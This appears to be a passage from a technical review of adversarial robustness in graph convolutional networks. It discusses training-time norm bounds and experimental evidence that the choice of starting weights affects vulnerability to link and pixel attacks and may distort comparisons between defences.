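With a small enough learning rate, each training step moves the weights by at most their distance to $W_*$, which is at most $\|W_t\|+\|W_*\|$. The norm after the step is therefore at most $2\|W_t\|+\|W_*\|$. Substituting this limit for each norm in the GCN bound gives a bound that grows with both the norm of the starting weights and the number of epochs.

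Taken literally, this bound is far too large to be useful. Ennadir and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The calculation allows every step to move directly away from $W_*$, although training is supposed to converge towards it. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate permits a growth factor closer to 1 than to 2, but even a factor of 1.01 per epoch would multiply the starting norm by about 20 over 300 epochs.

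Under a stronger assumption, the effect of training time reverses. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction around a single minimum, the limit becomes

$$\|W_t\|\le\left(1-\mu/\beta\right)^t\|W_0\|+2\|W_*\| ,$$

where μ and β are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The starting weights now matter less with every epoch, and longer training lowers the bound. Networks with hidden layers generally don't have strongly convex losses, so neither formula settles whether longer training makes them more vulnerable.

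The experiments provide better evidence, but the attacks in the graph tests changed links instead of features. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and CiteSeer and let attacks alter 10% to 40% of the links. As training continued, accuracy under attack rose and then fell, while accuracy on clean data levelled off. Starting weights with a higher variance made the attacks more successful, with gaps of 5 to 15 points at some of the larger attack budgets. Larger uniform or orthogonal starting weights had a similar effect.

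The closest test to a feature attack used PGD to alter the pixels of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and an ordinary neural network without a graph to classify them. It compared four common ways of choosing the network's starting weights. All four gave similar accuracy on clean images, but at an attack budget of 0.1 the best and worst differed by about 60 points. No one has yet tested whether starting weights matter as much when an adversary edits node features.

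Such differences could distort comparisons between defences. GCORN's average lead over Parseval regularisation was only 2.7 points, less than the gaps that starting weights alone produced in some of the link attacks. Abbahaddou and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, which averages out variation between random draws but not the effect of the distribution they came from. Dividing each table by its largest stretch factor removes the overall scale of the starting weights, so a fair comparison would also tune that scale and the stopping time for the ordinary GCN.
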